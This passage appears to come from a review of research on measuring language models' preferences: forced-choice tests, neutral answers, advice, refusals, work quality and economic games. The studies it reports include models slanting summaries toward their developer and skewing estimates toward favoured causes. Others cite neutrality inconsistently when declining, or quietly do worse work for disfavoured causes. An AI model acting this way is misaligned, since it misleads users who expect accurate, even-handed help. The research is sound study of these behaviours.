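People who ask a chatbot for help rarely offer it two lettered options. According to Mahajan and colleagues, the same 2025 paper found that models shifted from "protective" towards "personal" values when they no longer had to pick one of two answers. If so, forced-choice tests overstate how protective models are in conversation. Zhang and colleagues' findings point in a similar direction, since eight of their ten models gave more weight to self-direction (independent thought and action) in the dilemmas.

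Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, had already warned about constrained formats. They studied the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions with four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", none of them neutral. Of 12 earlier papers that gave this test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to make the model choose. Without such a prompt, four of the ten models they tested never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model gave one only 75.8% of the time.

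Röttger and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to take a clear stance on each proposition in free text, for instance in a blog post. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition, so part of the reversal probably comes from a general tendency to accept statements in the multiple-choice format or dispute them in free text. GPT-3.5 also gave contradictory answers on 23 propositions across ten versions of the multiple-choice prompt that differed only slightly in wording.

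Both models date from 2023, and newer ones may be more consistent. Röttger and colleagues advise researchers to test models in the setting they care about and to limit their claims to that setting, which is sensible for newer models too. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) still uses the same fixed-format test because it gives a consistent basis for comparing many models, but acknowledges that the results don't describe unconstrained political reasoning.

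*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) extends the comparison to advice by measuring the value-action gap, a mismatch between the values a model states and the actions it produces. GPT-4o rephrased 1,194 existing scenarios into 4,941 requests for help with a decision. For each request, a model marked whether its advice should encourage, discourage or be neutral towards each of ten values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. In separate runs, it either replied straight away or worked through four steps of reasoning first. Two other language models then judged which values each text encouraged or discouraged. Their agreement with human annotators was about 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

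In this design, the model states its values for the particular scenario, so a mismatch can't come from moving from an abstract principle to a concrete case. Any mismatch must arise between rating the values and writing the advice, or in the judging.

Rakshit and colleagues scored the match with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages performance over the three labels so that a common label can't dominate the score. Random labels would score about 0.30. GPT-4o scored 0.451 when it replied straight away and 0.422 when it reasoned first. On a sample of 500 scenarios, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B also did worse after reasoning, while Gemini 3 Flash improved from 0.477 to 0.498. GPT-4o often mentioned power, achievement and stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of its advice. It was more likely to keep security and universalism. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that post-training may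 favour socially acceptable values in the final reply.

They call this pattern pseudo-deliberation, reasoning that looks principled but doesn't align the reply with the model's values. The name implies a more serious failure than the scores establish. A reply that omits a value is scored as neutral towards it, so a model loses marks for every value it favoured but didn't mention, even though good advice may need only two or three of the ten. The model also reasoned in four steps set by the prompt, which may work differently from the reasoning that newer models learn in training.

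A further experiment shows that replies can express more of the stated values than they usually do. Rakshit and colleagues had a group of language models audit GPT-4o's finished replies against its stated values and rewrite them. After two rounds, the score for matching those values rose from 0.451 to 0.577. Auditing only the reasoning raised it from 0.432 to 0.444. The auditors used the same judging procedure as the final test, which may inflate the gains. But human annotators who didn't know which reply had been rewritten also judged the rewritten one a better match in 65.2% of the comparisons where they picked one.

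### What a neutral answer means

Gu and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of their averages because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions, even when told to choose. It did take sides in concrete cases. They attribute its neutrality to shallow training that helps the model avoid criticism, but a model whose priorities really depend on the case would behave the same way.

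The correct answer to some questions is conditional. *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of whether a company should put profit or employee well-being first. A model could weigh financial return, employee welfare and long-term sustainability, but the question doesn't specify the weights, so any unconditional answer has to assume them. However, models don't reliably detect when a question lacks the information needed for a definite answer. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models often filled gaps in the information about someone's preferences with assumptions, for example by completing a partial ranking alphabetically. Offering an explicit "uncertain" option solved the problem in some settings but not in others.

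Training alone can also produce neutrality. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained to take no stance, partly on answers written under an instruction to be neutral. A judge model classed 96.1% of its answers to one set of questions as neutral, and 45.4% of its answers to another. Differences between commercial models suggest that developers' choices matter. In *MillStone* (2025), Claude Opus 4 often declined to take a stance when asked for one, for example in 74.4% of its answers about reparations for slavery. The other models declined 0.2% of the time on average. The comparison is inexact because the researchers tested four of the nine models on only ten of the issues.

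A model that sounds neutral can still have a preference. Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the replies that their test had counted as invalid. In 95 of them, the model emphasised that it couldn't express an opinion, yet in 22 of the 100 it argued for only one side. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that telling models to be neutral did little to reduce their bias towards themselves. Under that instruction, ChatGPT-4o still favoured GPT over Gemini with an average score of 0.855, where 0.5 would be even-handed. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) points out that when a model is trained to deny having some property, its denial is not evidence for or against its having that property.

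Researchers could help separate the explanations by forcing the choice many times, with the options in both orders. A model with no preference should split about evenly, one with a weak preference should lean slightly to one side, and one with a strong preference that it was trained not to disclose should pick the same option nearly every time. But forcing the choice may create the lean, so this evidence needs support from other tests.

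Another test for indifference is to make one option slightly better, much as changing the amount of money changed GPT-4o's choice between cash and a car. If a model still stays neutral, indifference is a poor explanation. The model may instead be unable to rank the two options, or it may have been trained not to answer.

Specifying the circumstances would test whether "depends" is meant literally. If the model's preference is conditional, it should make a definite choice, in a direction that the added details predict. If "depends" is a trained refusal, it should persist, especially on controversial topics. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) makes the conditional reading more plausible because, as its title states, several underlying rankings predict a model's choices better than one. If circumstances determine which ranking applies, "depends" is an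 accurate answer.

Longer exchanges are harder to interpret. *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs* (2025) found that GPT models refused to give opinions much less often when prompted to reason or reflect. The reasoning may have revealed an existing preference or produced a new one. In an example from *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a user argues for decriminalising abortion throughout the conversation. The model first notes arguments on several sides, then favours decriminalisation by the fourth turn, but it may simply be giving way to the user.

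The same paper therefore includes an indirect test in which the simulated user never asks for an opinion, but argues for a position in one condition and against it in another. A model that concedes to only one side probably leans that way, while one that concedes to both is just agreeing with the user.

Researchers could also look for undisclosed views inside the network. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) raises the possibility that models represent political views that ordinary prompts don't bring out, although an initial screening of the models' replies found no sign of such views. Even a clear internal representation of a view would be ambiguous evidence that the model holds it, because a model has to represent any view it describes. Tasks that never ask for the model's opinion, but in which a preference could still affect the result, would provide better evidence.

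## What measured preferences predict: advice, refusals and quality of work

In two experiments, researchers used one set of queries to measure each model's ranking, then used separate queries to give the model a task that would benefit something it had ranked high or low. Slama and colleagues recorded the advice the models gave, how often they refused and how many questions they answered correctly. Zhou and Ackerman had judges compare the quality of the models' writing.

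### Advice that follows the ranking

Slama and colleagues used 72 recipients of donations, for which "charity" is again a stand-in. They asked each of five models which of two charities had the most positive impact on the world, and covered all 2,556 pairs five times, alternating the order. Every charity began each round with 1,500 points and ended it with

E = 1500 + 32 × (wins − expected wins)

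Because all the charities start with the same score, each is expected to win half its comparisons, and the final scores rank them by how often they won. A charity that beat all 71 others would score 2,636. This ranking had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 with the models' direct rankings of 36 of the charities. The models could also sort the charities' names alphabetically with almost no errors, and alphabetical order was nearly unrelated to their preferences.

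In separate queries, a user who had won $1,000 asked which of two charities should get the money. Slama and colleagues scored this advice in the same way, and it correlated with the preference scores at 0.94 to 0.98. In another version, the user had won $100,000 and wanted to divide it among 36 charities. The sums the models suggested correlated with their rankings at 0.80 to 0.91.

The agreement is less surprising given how similar the questions are. The ranking question was about impact on the world, and a person who asks where to donate usually wants the money to do good. A model could give matching answers because it has one opinion about which charities do most good, without favouring any of them in another way. The request to divide $100,000 also included an instruction to give larger sums to the "more useful" recipients, and following it would nearly reproduce the model's ranking.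 This makes little difference to the user, since the ranking shapes the recommendation either way. But the agreement gives us less reason to expect the ranking to affect tasks where nobody has asked which charity is better.

The prompts also pushed the models to choose. Slama and colleagues conceded in the prompt that the decision was subjective, and either told the model to begin with a statement of compliance or wrote that statement at the start of its reply. At least 93.3% of the queries then produced a valid answer. The researchers did not measure the advice without the concession, so it is unknown how much of the agreement between advice and rankings depends on it. The concession can explain why a model was willing to pick a charity, but not why it picked the one it had ranked higher. The ranking question contained a similar concession, which made the two questions even more alike.

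Models can also influence a decision without recommending anything. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Value Leakage* with a question about careers. The user has an interesting job and a better-paid but duller offer, and asks only for relevant research papers with short summaries. All the Claude models they tested presented the research as more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can reshape their jobs in 50% of its answers when Anthropic had made the offer, and in 15% when the user already worked there. OpenAI's models showed no bias towards their own company, and Gemini models leaned slightly against Google. Betley and colleagues inferred the preference for Anthropic from behaviour of this kind and did not measure it separately, but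 the example is closer to ordinary advice than a choice between two named charities is.

### Refusals that depend on the beneficiary

To study refusals, Slama and colleagues took away the prepared openings and repeated each donation question until the model gave a valid answer, up to 100 times. All five models needed more attempts when the question involved charities they had ranked low. The correlation between the two orders ranged from 0.57 for Model A to 0.83 for Model C. (The models are anonymous. A and B come from one provider, and C, D and E from another.)

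The size of the effect varied far more than these correlations suggest. Slama and colleagues fitted the number of attempts to the scores of both charities, x and y, measured in standard deviations from the average. For Model D the result was

attempts = constant − 15.5x − 19.6y + 8.2xy

If both charities are one standard deviation below average, x and y are both −1, and the model needs about 43 more attempts than for two average charities. The same calculation for Model A gives about one extra attempt. Model D's figure depends partly on how the researchers counted failures, because 37% of its queries reached the limit and they recorded each one as 101 attempts. When the researchers excluded these queries, they had to drop Model D, but the other four models still refused more often for charities they ranked low.

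Models C, D and E also gave different reasons for refusing depending on the charities' rank. A language model sorted the refusals by reason. For the lowest-ranked quarter of charities, between 51% and 61% of these models' refusals called the choice a personal decision, and 27% to 30% appealed to neutrality. For the highest-ranked quarter, 96% to 99% called it a personal decision and almost none mentioned neutrality. Model B appealed to neutrality nearly every time, whichever charities were involved. A user who reads that the assistant has to stay neutral cannot tell that it would have given a different reason, or answered, if asked about another charity.

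These findings don't prove that a low ranking causes refusals. Some charities may be controversial, and training could teach a model both to rank such charities low and to avoid discussing them. Slama and colleagues describe their findings as correlations and suggest changing a model's preferences by intervening on its internal activity, to see whether its behaviour also changes.

### Small differences in accuracy

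For the reading test, Slama and colleagues took 9,427 yes-or-no questions from the training portion of BoolQ, a public reading dataset, and calculated each model's accuracy for each of the 72 charities that could receive the user's prize. In the table below, a positive number means the model did more for charities it had ranked higher. An asterisk marks correlations that did not meet the study's threshold for statistical significance.

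| Model | Advice between two charities | Division of $100,000 | Willingness to advise | Reading accuracy | Willingness to answer reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.15* | never refused |
| B | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.55 | never refused |
| C | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.66 | −0.24* | −0.54 |
| E | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.81 | −0.10* | 0.23* |

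Model C's accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred charities to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427, even though the rank correlation between preference and accuracy was 0.64. Rank correlation measures how consistently accuracy rises with preference, not how much it rises, so a very small but steady difference can produce a high correlation when each charity's figure is based on thousands of questions.

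Slama and colleagues decided in advance that an effect in two of the five models would count as weak evidence. On a second set of 3,270 questions, Models B and C again did slightly better for charities they preferred, while Model D did significantly worse for charities it preferred. On that set, mentioning any charity may have mattered more than which charity was mentioned. Models B and C answered more accurately when a charity stood to gain than when they saw the question alone or when the user needed the prize to support a family.

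These accuracy figures include only questions that the models answered. In an early version, refusals were so common and seemed so closely related to preference that the researchers could not interpret the accuracy data. They therefore used the prepared openings here too, and studied refusals separately on 500 questions. Model C refused more often when the money would go to a charity it ranked low, while Model D refused more often when it would go to one it ranked high. Model C also objected to cheating more often for charities it ranked low, although the user asked for the same help in the same competition every time. If preferences affect this kind of work, they may mainly change whether the model answers and have little effect on accuracy.

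The remaining tests used agentic tasks, in which a model works through several steps with tools such as web search and a command line. Slama and colleagues chose 53 of the easier tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 16 of the easier hacking challenges from Cybench. Success would raise money for one of the model's five most preferred or five least preferred charities. No model's performance differed significantly between the two groups of charities on either benchmark.

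They warn that these tests could have missed a small effect, and a rough calculation shows how large an effect would have had to be. To detect a difference between two groups of n runs four times out of five, the difference has to be at least about

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the success rate. Each group had 1,325 runs on GAIA and 400 on Cybench. At a success rate of 50%, the smallest detectable difference is about 5 percentage points on GAIA and 10 on Cybench. At 90%, it is about 3 and 6. (The formula treats the runs as independent. Both groups attempted the same tasks, which should make the real comparison somewhat more sensitive.) Model C's difference in reading accuracy was 0.6 points, so an effect of that size would almost certainly have gone unnoticed. When the researchers reanalysed the reading data with only the ten charities from the agentic tests, Model B's effect was no longer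 significant either.

### Writing for a prize

Zhou and Ackerman chose tasks where quality can vary more than in a true-or-false answer. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese passages into English. The researchers had already fitted each model's utilities for four kinds of outcome: people of various religions saved, people of various countries saved, animals saved, and political policies enacted.

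For each comparison, the model did the same task twice. Each prompt included an outcome that a sponsor would fund if the work won, one from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. The outcomes could differ greatly even by ordinary moral standards, such as saving a thousand lives versus one. Three other language models then compared the two pieces in both orders without seeing what was at stake, and the majority decided the winner.

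There were 8,400 comparisons, 75 for each combination of model, task and kind of outcome. The judges called 54% of them ties, which the win rates exclude. In the rest, work for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Grant abstracts came closest to showing an effect, with a win rate of 53.8%, while the rate for translations was 47.9%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage for the high-ranked outcome.

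This null result could simply mean that the models already write as well as they can, that the judges can't detect small differences in quality, or that the models ignore the sentence about the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran three more comparisons with the same tasks and judges.

| Difference between the two prompts | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
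| Added instruction to make a great effort, against no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, against "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

(The win rate belongs to the prompt named first.)

In the effort and role comparisons, both prompts promised the same healthcare project at a children's hospital, so only the added wording could affect the quality of the work. The effort instruction produced clearly better work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the "world-class" wording did so in 10. The models could evidently write better than they did by default, and the judges could detect the improvement. On the Elo scale used earlier, the effort instruction added about 208 points, while promising a high-ranked outcome added about 8.

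The effort instruction also changed features of the texts that can be measured independently of the judges' overall verdict. Reports on technical failures grew by an average of 66 words and essays by 17, and the vocabulary became more varied. The judges tended to prefer longer texts, so length may explain part of the gain. But a fourth model scored separate qualities, such as depth of argument, and these scores were still higher after the researchers adjusted for length. When the prompt demanded effort, 88.1% of all the features they tracked moved in the direction the judges preferred. For high-ranked outcomes, the share was 52.5%, about what chance would produce.

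Two further checks make it less likely that the choice of outcomes explains this result. If models cared about the outcomes only when the stakes were high, the high-ranked outcome should have won more often as the gap in utility grew, but there was no reliable trend. High-ranked outcomes also did no better than the plain prompt about the children's hospital, with a win rate of 48.6%. The models still had room to improve, since the effort instruction had easily beaten that prompt.

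None of the comparisons showed that a promised outcome, however good, could improve the work. The prompts that demanded effort or called the model "world-class" did not promise any outcome, and the harmful causes showed only that a promised outcome can make the work worse. Perhaps no promised reward improves these models' writing, in which case the test reveals little about the rankings in particular. The choice of tasks also matters. Ackerman has explained that the researchers turned to writing after a strongly worded prompt failed to raise scores on standard tests of mathematics, science and coding. Extra effort may not have raised scores on the reading test either. That test had no comparison showing that effort could improve accuracy, so its small effects are harder to interpret than the null result for writing.

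### When effort does follow liking

Other evidence suggests that models sometimes work harder for recipients they like. In an exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues, an agent had to send a small amount of bitcoin to a named recipient, but the payment tool failed every time. The researchers counted how many times the agent tried before it gave up. In separate queries, they asked the same model to rate from 0 to 100 how much it would like $10 to go to each recipient. The correlation between the number of attempts and the rating was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

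The models may have been more persistent with some recipients because they liked them, or because they were more cautious about the others. All three refused to send money to a charity linked to Hamas, and GPT-5.5 refused to send it to the Democratic National Committee in all 50 runs. Betley and colleagues removed the refusals before counting, but a model that is wary of a sensitive recipient might still rate it low and stop sooner when the payment fails. An agent that gives up and consults the user after three errors also isn't necessarily doing worse work.

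Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found a link between models' stated motivation and the quality of their work across a much wider range of tasks. Five older models, including GPT-4o, did more than 1,300 tasks and rated their motivation for them from 0 to 100. The correlation between these ratings and quality, as judged by a language model, was 0.33 for ratings given beforehand and 0.41 for ratings given afterwards. The correlation with answer length was weaker, between 0.18 and 0.30. Wang and colleagues used length as a crude measure of effort in their study of tedious tasks because they had nothing better, and they acknowledge that a model's effort might involve more than the number of words it produces.

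Comparing different tasks is difficult because some are harder than others. For example, no model could complete the task of counting from 1 to 1 billion, and models also rated it as unmotivating. Ackerman has argued that a model's report of how much it would like a task may be a prediction of how well it will do it. The data are compatible with this, because overall motivation was closely related to the models' ratings of their mastery and fear of the task, as well as to their interest in it. Zhou and Ackerman avoid the problem by keeping the task the same and changing only what success would bring.

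In one experiment, Nahum and colleagues also kept the task fixed and put a short message before it. Promises, threats and encouragement all raised the models' reported motivation but had mixed effects on quality. Messages that called the work meaningless or futile reliably lowered quality. The message about futility said there was "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction not to try. Even so, the results resemble Zhou and Ackerman's in that incentives did little to raise quality, while some negative messages lowered it.

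### Why advice and quality might differ

Slama and colleagues suggest that training in helpfulness suppresses preferences. This fits the contrast between advice and accuracy, but it fits the writing results less well. If helpfulness had already pushed the models to do their best, telling them to try harder would have changed little, yet the writing produced under that instruction won 76.8% of the comparisons. So preferences could have improved the writing, but none did. The results are still consistent with a weaker explanation, in which training sets a normal standard of work and models depart from it only when the prompt tells them to. Slama and colleagues propose comparing versions of a model with more and less helpfulness training, which would test both explanations.

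However, a model's preference for a good cause sometimes seems to distort its answers even when the user wants accuracy. Betley and colleagues asked models for their most accurate estimates of unusual quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend in which an estimate above a stated threshold would send a donation to a good cause, and one below it to a bad cause. Other prompts swapped the causes. The threshold was the median of the model's own estimates without the bet, so the estimates of a model that ignored the bet would benefit the good cause about half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro benefited the good cause about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58%.

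Another explanation is that the rankings are only learned associations. Slama and colleagues think this is probable for their own results, but they minimised the models' reasoning to measure automatic responses. A model that answers immediately has little opportunity to consider that a correct answer would send money to a charity it ranks low, and even less to decide how to respond. Their results therefore don't rule out preferences that affect behaviour only after deliberation.

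Zhou and Ackerman partly fill this gap by repeating the essay task with reasoning turned on. High-ranked outcomes still had no reliable effect. Together with the lack of any trend as the stakes grew, this is the best evidence that the fitted rankings don't work as incentives. But it doesn't show that models lack preferences that affect their behavior. In the bitcoin experiment, ratings predicted persistence to some extent, though an association could produce that effect without the model having a goal. The recipient in that experiment was part of the job itself, whereas the writing tasks mentioned it in one sentence about a sponsor and then told the model to focus solely on the topic.

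A third possibility is that the models treat the reward as fictional and so have no reason to work for it, since a sponsor is unlikely to save a thousand lives because a chatbot wrote a good essay. But in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, harmful causes presented in the same competition did change the writing. Replying to this objection, Ackerman added that two other language models had checked the models' written reasoning and found that it rarely contained doubts about the offer and much more often took it at face value.

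The reply weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Training may make a model wary of any text about biological weapons, for example, whether or not it believes the story, so its reaction to a harmful cause doesn't prove that it would believe in a good one. The models' reasoning also comes from separate runs, because they could not reason in the runs that produced the main results. But disbelief alone doesn't prevent an effect. In the giraffe experiment, most models recognised the bet as an attempt to manipulate them, and their estimates still moved towards the good cause. A note describing the prompt as an evaluation reduced the bias on average, so a model's beliefs about its situation probably matter somewhat. Wang and colleagues consider the problem less serious when models must carry out their choices, because a model that suspects a test still has to do the work it picks.

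The last explanation is that the model has discretion when asked for advice but not when answering a reading question. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Betley and colleagues, which varied the model's freedom while its preferences stayed the same. They first had models rate 100 leisure activities. In separate conversations, a group of friends asked the model to pick one of two activities completely at random.

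With no tools, GPT-5.5 tended to choose the activities it had rated higher, with a correlation of 0.82 between ratings and choices. With a tool that returned the exact time, the correlation fell to 0.53. The model often settled on a rule, such as choosing the first activity if the last digit was even, only after seeing the time. With a tool that flipped a coin, where the obvious rule is heads for the first option, the correlation was 0.14. GPT-5.5's preferences therefore had less influence when the task left it less freedom in choosing a rule. The ratings may partly reflect the model's assessment of what is good for the friends, and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting.

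Discretion can't be the whole explanation, because essays allow a great deal of it and the writing tests still found no effect. It may also matter whether the model can see which acceptable answer leads to the outcome it prefers. When giving advice, it only has to name the charity. In the giraffe experiment it has to choose a number on the right side of the threshold, and after a failed payment it has to try once more. To get the outcome it prefers by writing an essay, the model would have to write better than it normally does, without knowing what the judges want. This would explain most of the results so far, though nobody designed these experiments to test it. It fits reading questions less well, since a model could deliberately give the wrong answer to keep money from a charity it ranks low. The small effects there suggest that something else, perhaps training in honesty and helpfulness,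 discourages this.

Researchers could repeat the essay competition but let the model decide how many drafts to write before submitting one. If models wrote more drafts for outcomes they had ranked high, the original null result would have come from the difficulty of turning a preference into better prose. If they didn't, it would be more likely that the rankings don't motivate them.

### Worse work for harmful causes

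Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences measured by forced choice do not act as incentives. But they also found that models produced worse work for harmful causes, so we cannot conclude that values never affect quality. Grant abstracts declined most, winning only 29.9% of comparisons against abstracts with no cause attached. They were 20 words shorter on average and included less about risks and how to measure results.

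The outcomes in the main comparison came from each model's ranking, but the harmful causes did not. The researchers also removed every refusal they could detect, so the figures exclude the strongest reactions, though the remaining texts may still show some reluctance.

The rankings might still predict the quality of work for the lowest-ranked policies. When Zhou and Ackerman sorted their original comparisons by the gap in utility, the high-ranked side won 57.3% of the time in the tenth with the largest gaps. The win rate did not rise steadily with the gap, and one high value among ten could be chance. But Ackerman reports that the high value came entirely from the political policies, apparently because the models did worse work for policies they ranked low, not better work for those they ranked high. The lowest-ranked policies included a nationwide ban on abortion and wider use of the death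 penalty. If the pattern is real, a ranking could fail to predict quality for most causes and still identify a few that get worse work. A user writing in support of one of those causes would receive a finished text, with no refusal to indicate that the work was worse.

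## When objectives compete: strategic games and software agents

When a model names one of two charities, its answer is fairly direct evidence of which one it prefers. A single action in a longer task is weaker evidence because the model also has to work out where the action leads and how others will respond, and it may make a mistake or repeat its last move out of habit. A real preference can therefore have little effect on an agent's results, which is another possible reason why Slama and colleagues' agents did no better when success would benefit a charity they had ranked high. An action can also suggest a preference that the model doesn't have.

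### Several explanations for one move

Suppose a model and a partner each have 10 tokens and can put them into a common pool. The organiser multiplies the pool by 1.5 and splits it equally between the two. If the model contributes all its tokens, it gets 7.5 back and so loses 2.5, while the partner gains 7.5. Let w be the value the model places on a token for the partner, relative to one for itself. Contributing then changes its utility by

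ΔU = −2.5 + 7.5w

which is positive when w is more than one third.

If w is 0.5, a model that always took the better option would contribute every time. Real choices are less regular, so researchers use the logistic rule of the Bradley-Terry model, with an added precision λ that measures how closely choices follow utility:

P(contribute) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λΔU))

At w = 0.5, ΔU is 1.25. The model contributes 56% of the time if its precision is 0.2 and 92% of the time if its precision is 2, although its preference is the same in both cases.

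Two models with different preferences can also behave identically. A model with w = 0.35 and a precision of 2 contributes 56% of the time, as does the model with w = 0.5 and a precision of 0.2. Researchers have to change the stakes to tell them apart. If the partner's gain rises from 7.5 to 9.5 tokens, the first model contributes 84% of the time and the second, which is more generous but less consistent, contributes 61% of the time.

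In repeated play, a selfish model may also contribute in order to gain later. Suppose there are two rounds, and the partner contributes nothing in the first and copies the model's previous move in the second. If the model contributes 10 tokens in the first round, it loses 2.5 tokens immediately and gains 7.5 in the second. A selfish model will contribute if it values a token in the next round at more than one third of a token now. A selfish model that considers only the current round will keep everything. The first-round contribution could therefore reflect generosity or foresight. These two explanations predict different moves only in the final round, when contributing can't bring a future gain.

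### Estimating preferences and mistakes together

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated what models value and how reliably they act on it from the same set of moves. They described each outcome by the model's tokens X, the partner's tokens Y and an environmental effect E, and gave it the utility

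U = (1/10) × {m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + vE}

The weight on money is m, and a is the share of that weight that goes to the partner. The weight on the gap between the two payoffs is q, which is positive if the model dislikes the gap and negative if it likes it. The weight on the environment is v. The absolute values of m, q and v add up to 1. The threshold in the example above is a = 1/4. Because a is a share, a token for the partner is then worth a/(1 − a), or one third, as much as a token for the model.

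Five more numbers describe how a model turns these preferences into moves:

- a discount factor, which sets how much later gains count compared with immediate ones
- the probability ω that the model looks only one round ahead
- the precision of its choices
- a repetition bias, which makes the previous move more likely (or less likely, if the bias is negative)
- a lapse rate ε, the probability that the model picks a move at random

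In each round a player chooses a number from 0 to 10, so there are eleven possible moves. The probability of any one of them is

P(move) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)P_far + ωP_near] + ε/11

P_far and P_near extend the logistic rule to eleven options. P_far is for a model that considers all the remaining rounds, and P_near is for one that considers only the current round. With a lapse rate of 10%, even a pointless move has a probability of at least 0.9%.

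The fitting procedure searches for values of all these numbers that make the recorded moves likely. It starts by assuming that models usually plan well and choose precisely, and it attributes moves to habit or error only when the moves support that explanation. It can still confuse the two kinds of number, because a low contribution may come from indifference to the partner or from short planning. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a unique way to separate them.

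Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B played three games in which private gain conflicts with shared interests. The public goods game works like the example above, with varying returns and an environmental effect that can be good or bad. In the collective-risk game, both players may lose some or all of the tokens they kept if their joint contribution falls below a threshold. In the resource game, players draw on a shared stock that regrows but collapses if they take too much, and each unit of effort earns less as total effort rises.

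These games make cooperation ambiguous in different ways. In the collective-risk game, suppose the contributions are d tokens short of the threshold. If the players then lose a fraction f of their remaining tokens with probability r, a selfish player gains by covering the shortfall whenever

d < 10 × r × f

Paying 4 tokens is good insurance against an even chance of losing everything. Similarly, restraint in the resource game can increase a player's own earnings as well as preserve the stock.

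The partner was a script, and the prompt included its rule, such as copying the model's last move. This removed most of the uncertainty about the partner's moves. Abels and colleagues created 500 scenarios of one to five rounds for each game, varying the stakes, the players' starting wealth and the partner's rule. They repeated 100 of the scenarios ten times to measure how much a model's moves varied in identical scenarios.

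For comparison, Abels and colleagues gave the same models 15 tests with a total of 220 menus of options. Ten of the tests came from existing research on people. For example, some menus offered different ways to divide tokens between the model and another person, and others offered a choice between keeping tokens and sending them to an environmental non-profit. They fitted the same utility formula to these one-step choices so they could compare the weights directly with those from the games.

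### Generous in menus, selfish in games

In the control condition, the prompt did not tell the models what to care about. In the menus, all three models valued another person's tokens about as much as their own and gave the environment a high weight. In the games, they gave the partner's money almost no weight relative to their own, and they gave the environment much less weight than in the menus. The weight on inequality was close to zero in both.

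Different weights can still lead to the same moves, so Abels and colleagues used the numbers fitted to the menus to predict moves in the final round of each game. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models' actual moves earned them more than predicted. The difference was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept most of the gains for themselves although the predicted outcome was fairly balanced. Environmental outcomes were often worse than predicted, but this varied between models and games.

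Poor long-term planning can't explain these differences, because nothing follows the final round, but the wording might. In most of the environmental menus, the environment's share went to an organisation with a stated cause. In the games, the environmental effect was a number in its own units, reported to both players alongside their earnings. A model might care about a cause without caring about such a number. It may also assume that the aim of a game with rounds and earnings is to collect tokens. Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game, so they did not test how much the wording mattered.

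They then repeated the menus and the games with 24 persona profiles, which are instructions about what to care about. One told the model to care only about its own payoff, for example, and another to balance other people's welfare, equality and the environment. The fitted weights mostly followed the instructions. Their correlation with the intended weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the resource game and 0.83 in the menus. (These figures measure how well the models followed instructions, not how well one test predicts another.)

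Measured weights matched the intended ones most closely for extreme instructions. Profiles with intended weights on money of one third and one half had nearly the same average measured weight in the games, 0.471 and 0.484. A profile that cared only about the environment should have an environmental weight of 1. Its average was 0.985 in the collective-risk game and 0.945 in the menus, but 0.423 in the resource game. The models may have followed this instruction less faithfully there, or the resource game may be a poor test of motive, because moves that protect the stock can also make money.

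### Predicting one game from another

If the fitted weights hold beyond one game, they should help predict moves in another. Abels and colleagues used the preferences and decision habits fitted to each game to predict moves in the other two, without refitting. They compared these predictions with ones based on a hypothetical player that had exactly the intended preferences and almost never made a mistake.

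Three models and six directions of transfer gave 18 comparisons. In 15 of them, the transferred numbers predicted the exact move at least as well as the imaginary player did, and in the other three they were only modestly worse. In all 18, they better predicted the distribution of moves on the scale from 0 to 10. The collective-risk game was the best source for predicting the other two games, perhaps because it combines the immediate cost of contributing with the risk of a shared loss.

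Abels and colleagues conclude that preferences fitted to one game help predict play in others, while those fitted to the menus do not consistently predict play. But they tested these two claims differently. They compared the menu-based predictions with the models' actual moves, in the control condition and only in final rounds. They tested transfer between games with personas, in all rounds, against a hypothetical player that almost never errs. This player is easy to beat on some measures because it assigns almost no probability to second-best moves, so its score drops sharply whenever a real model makes one.

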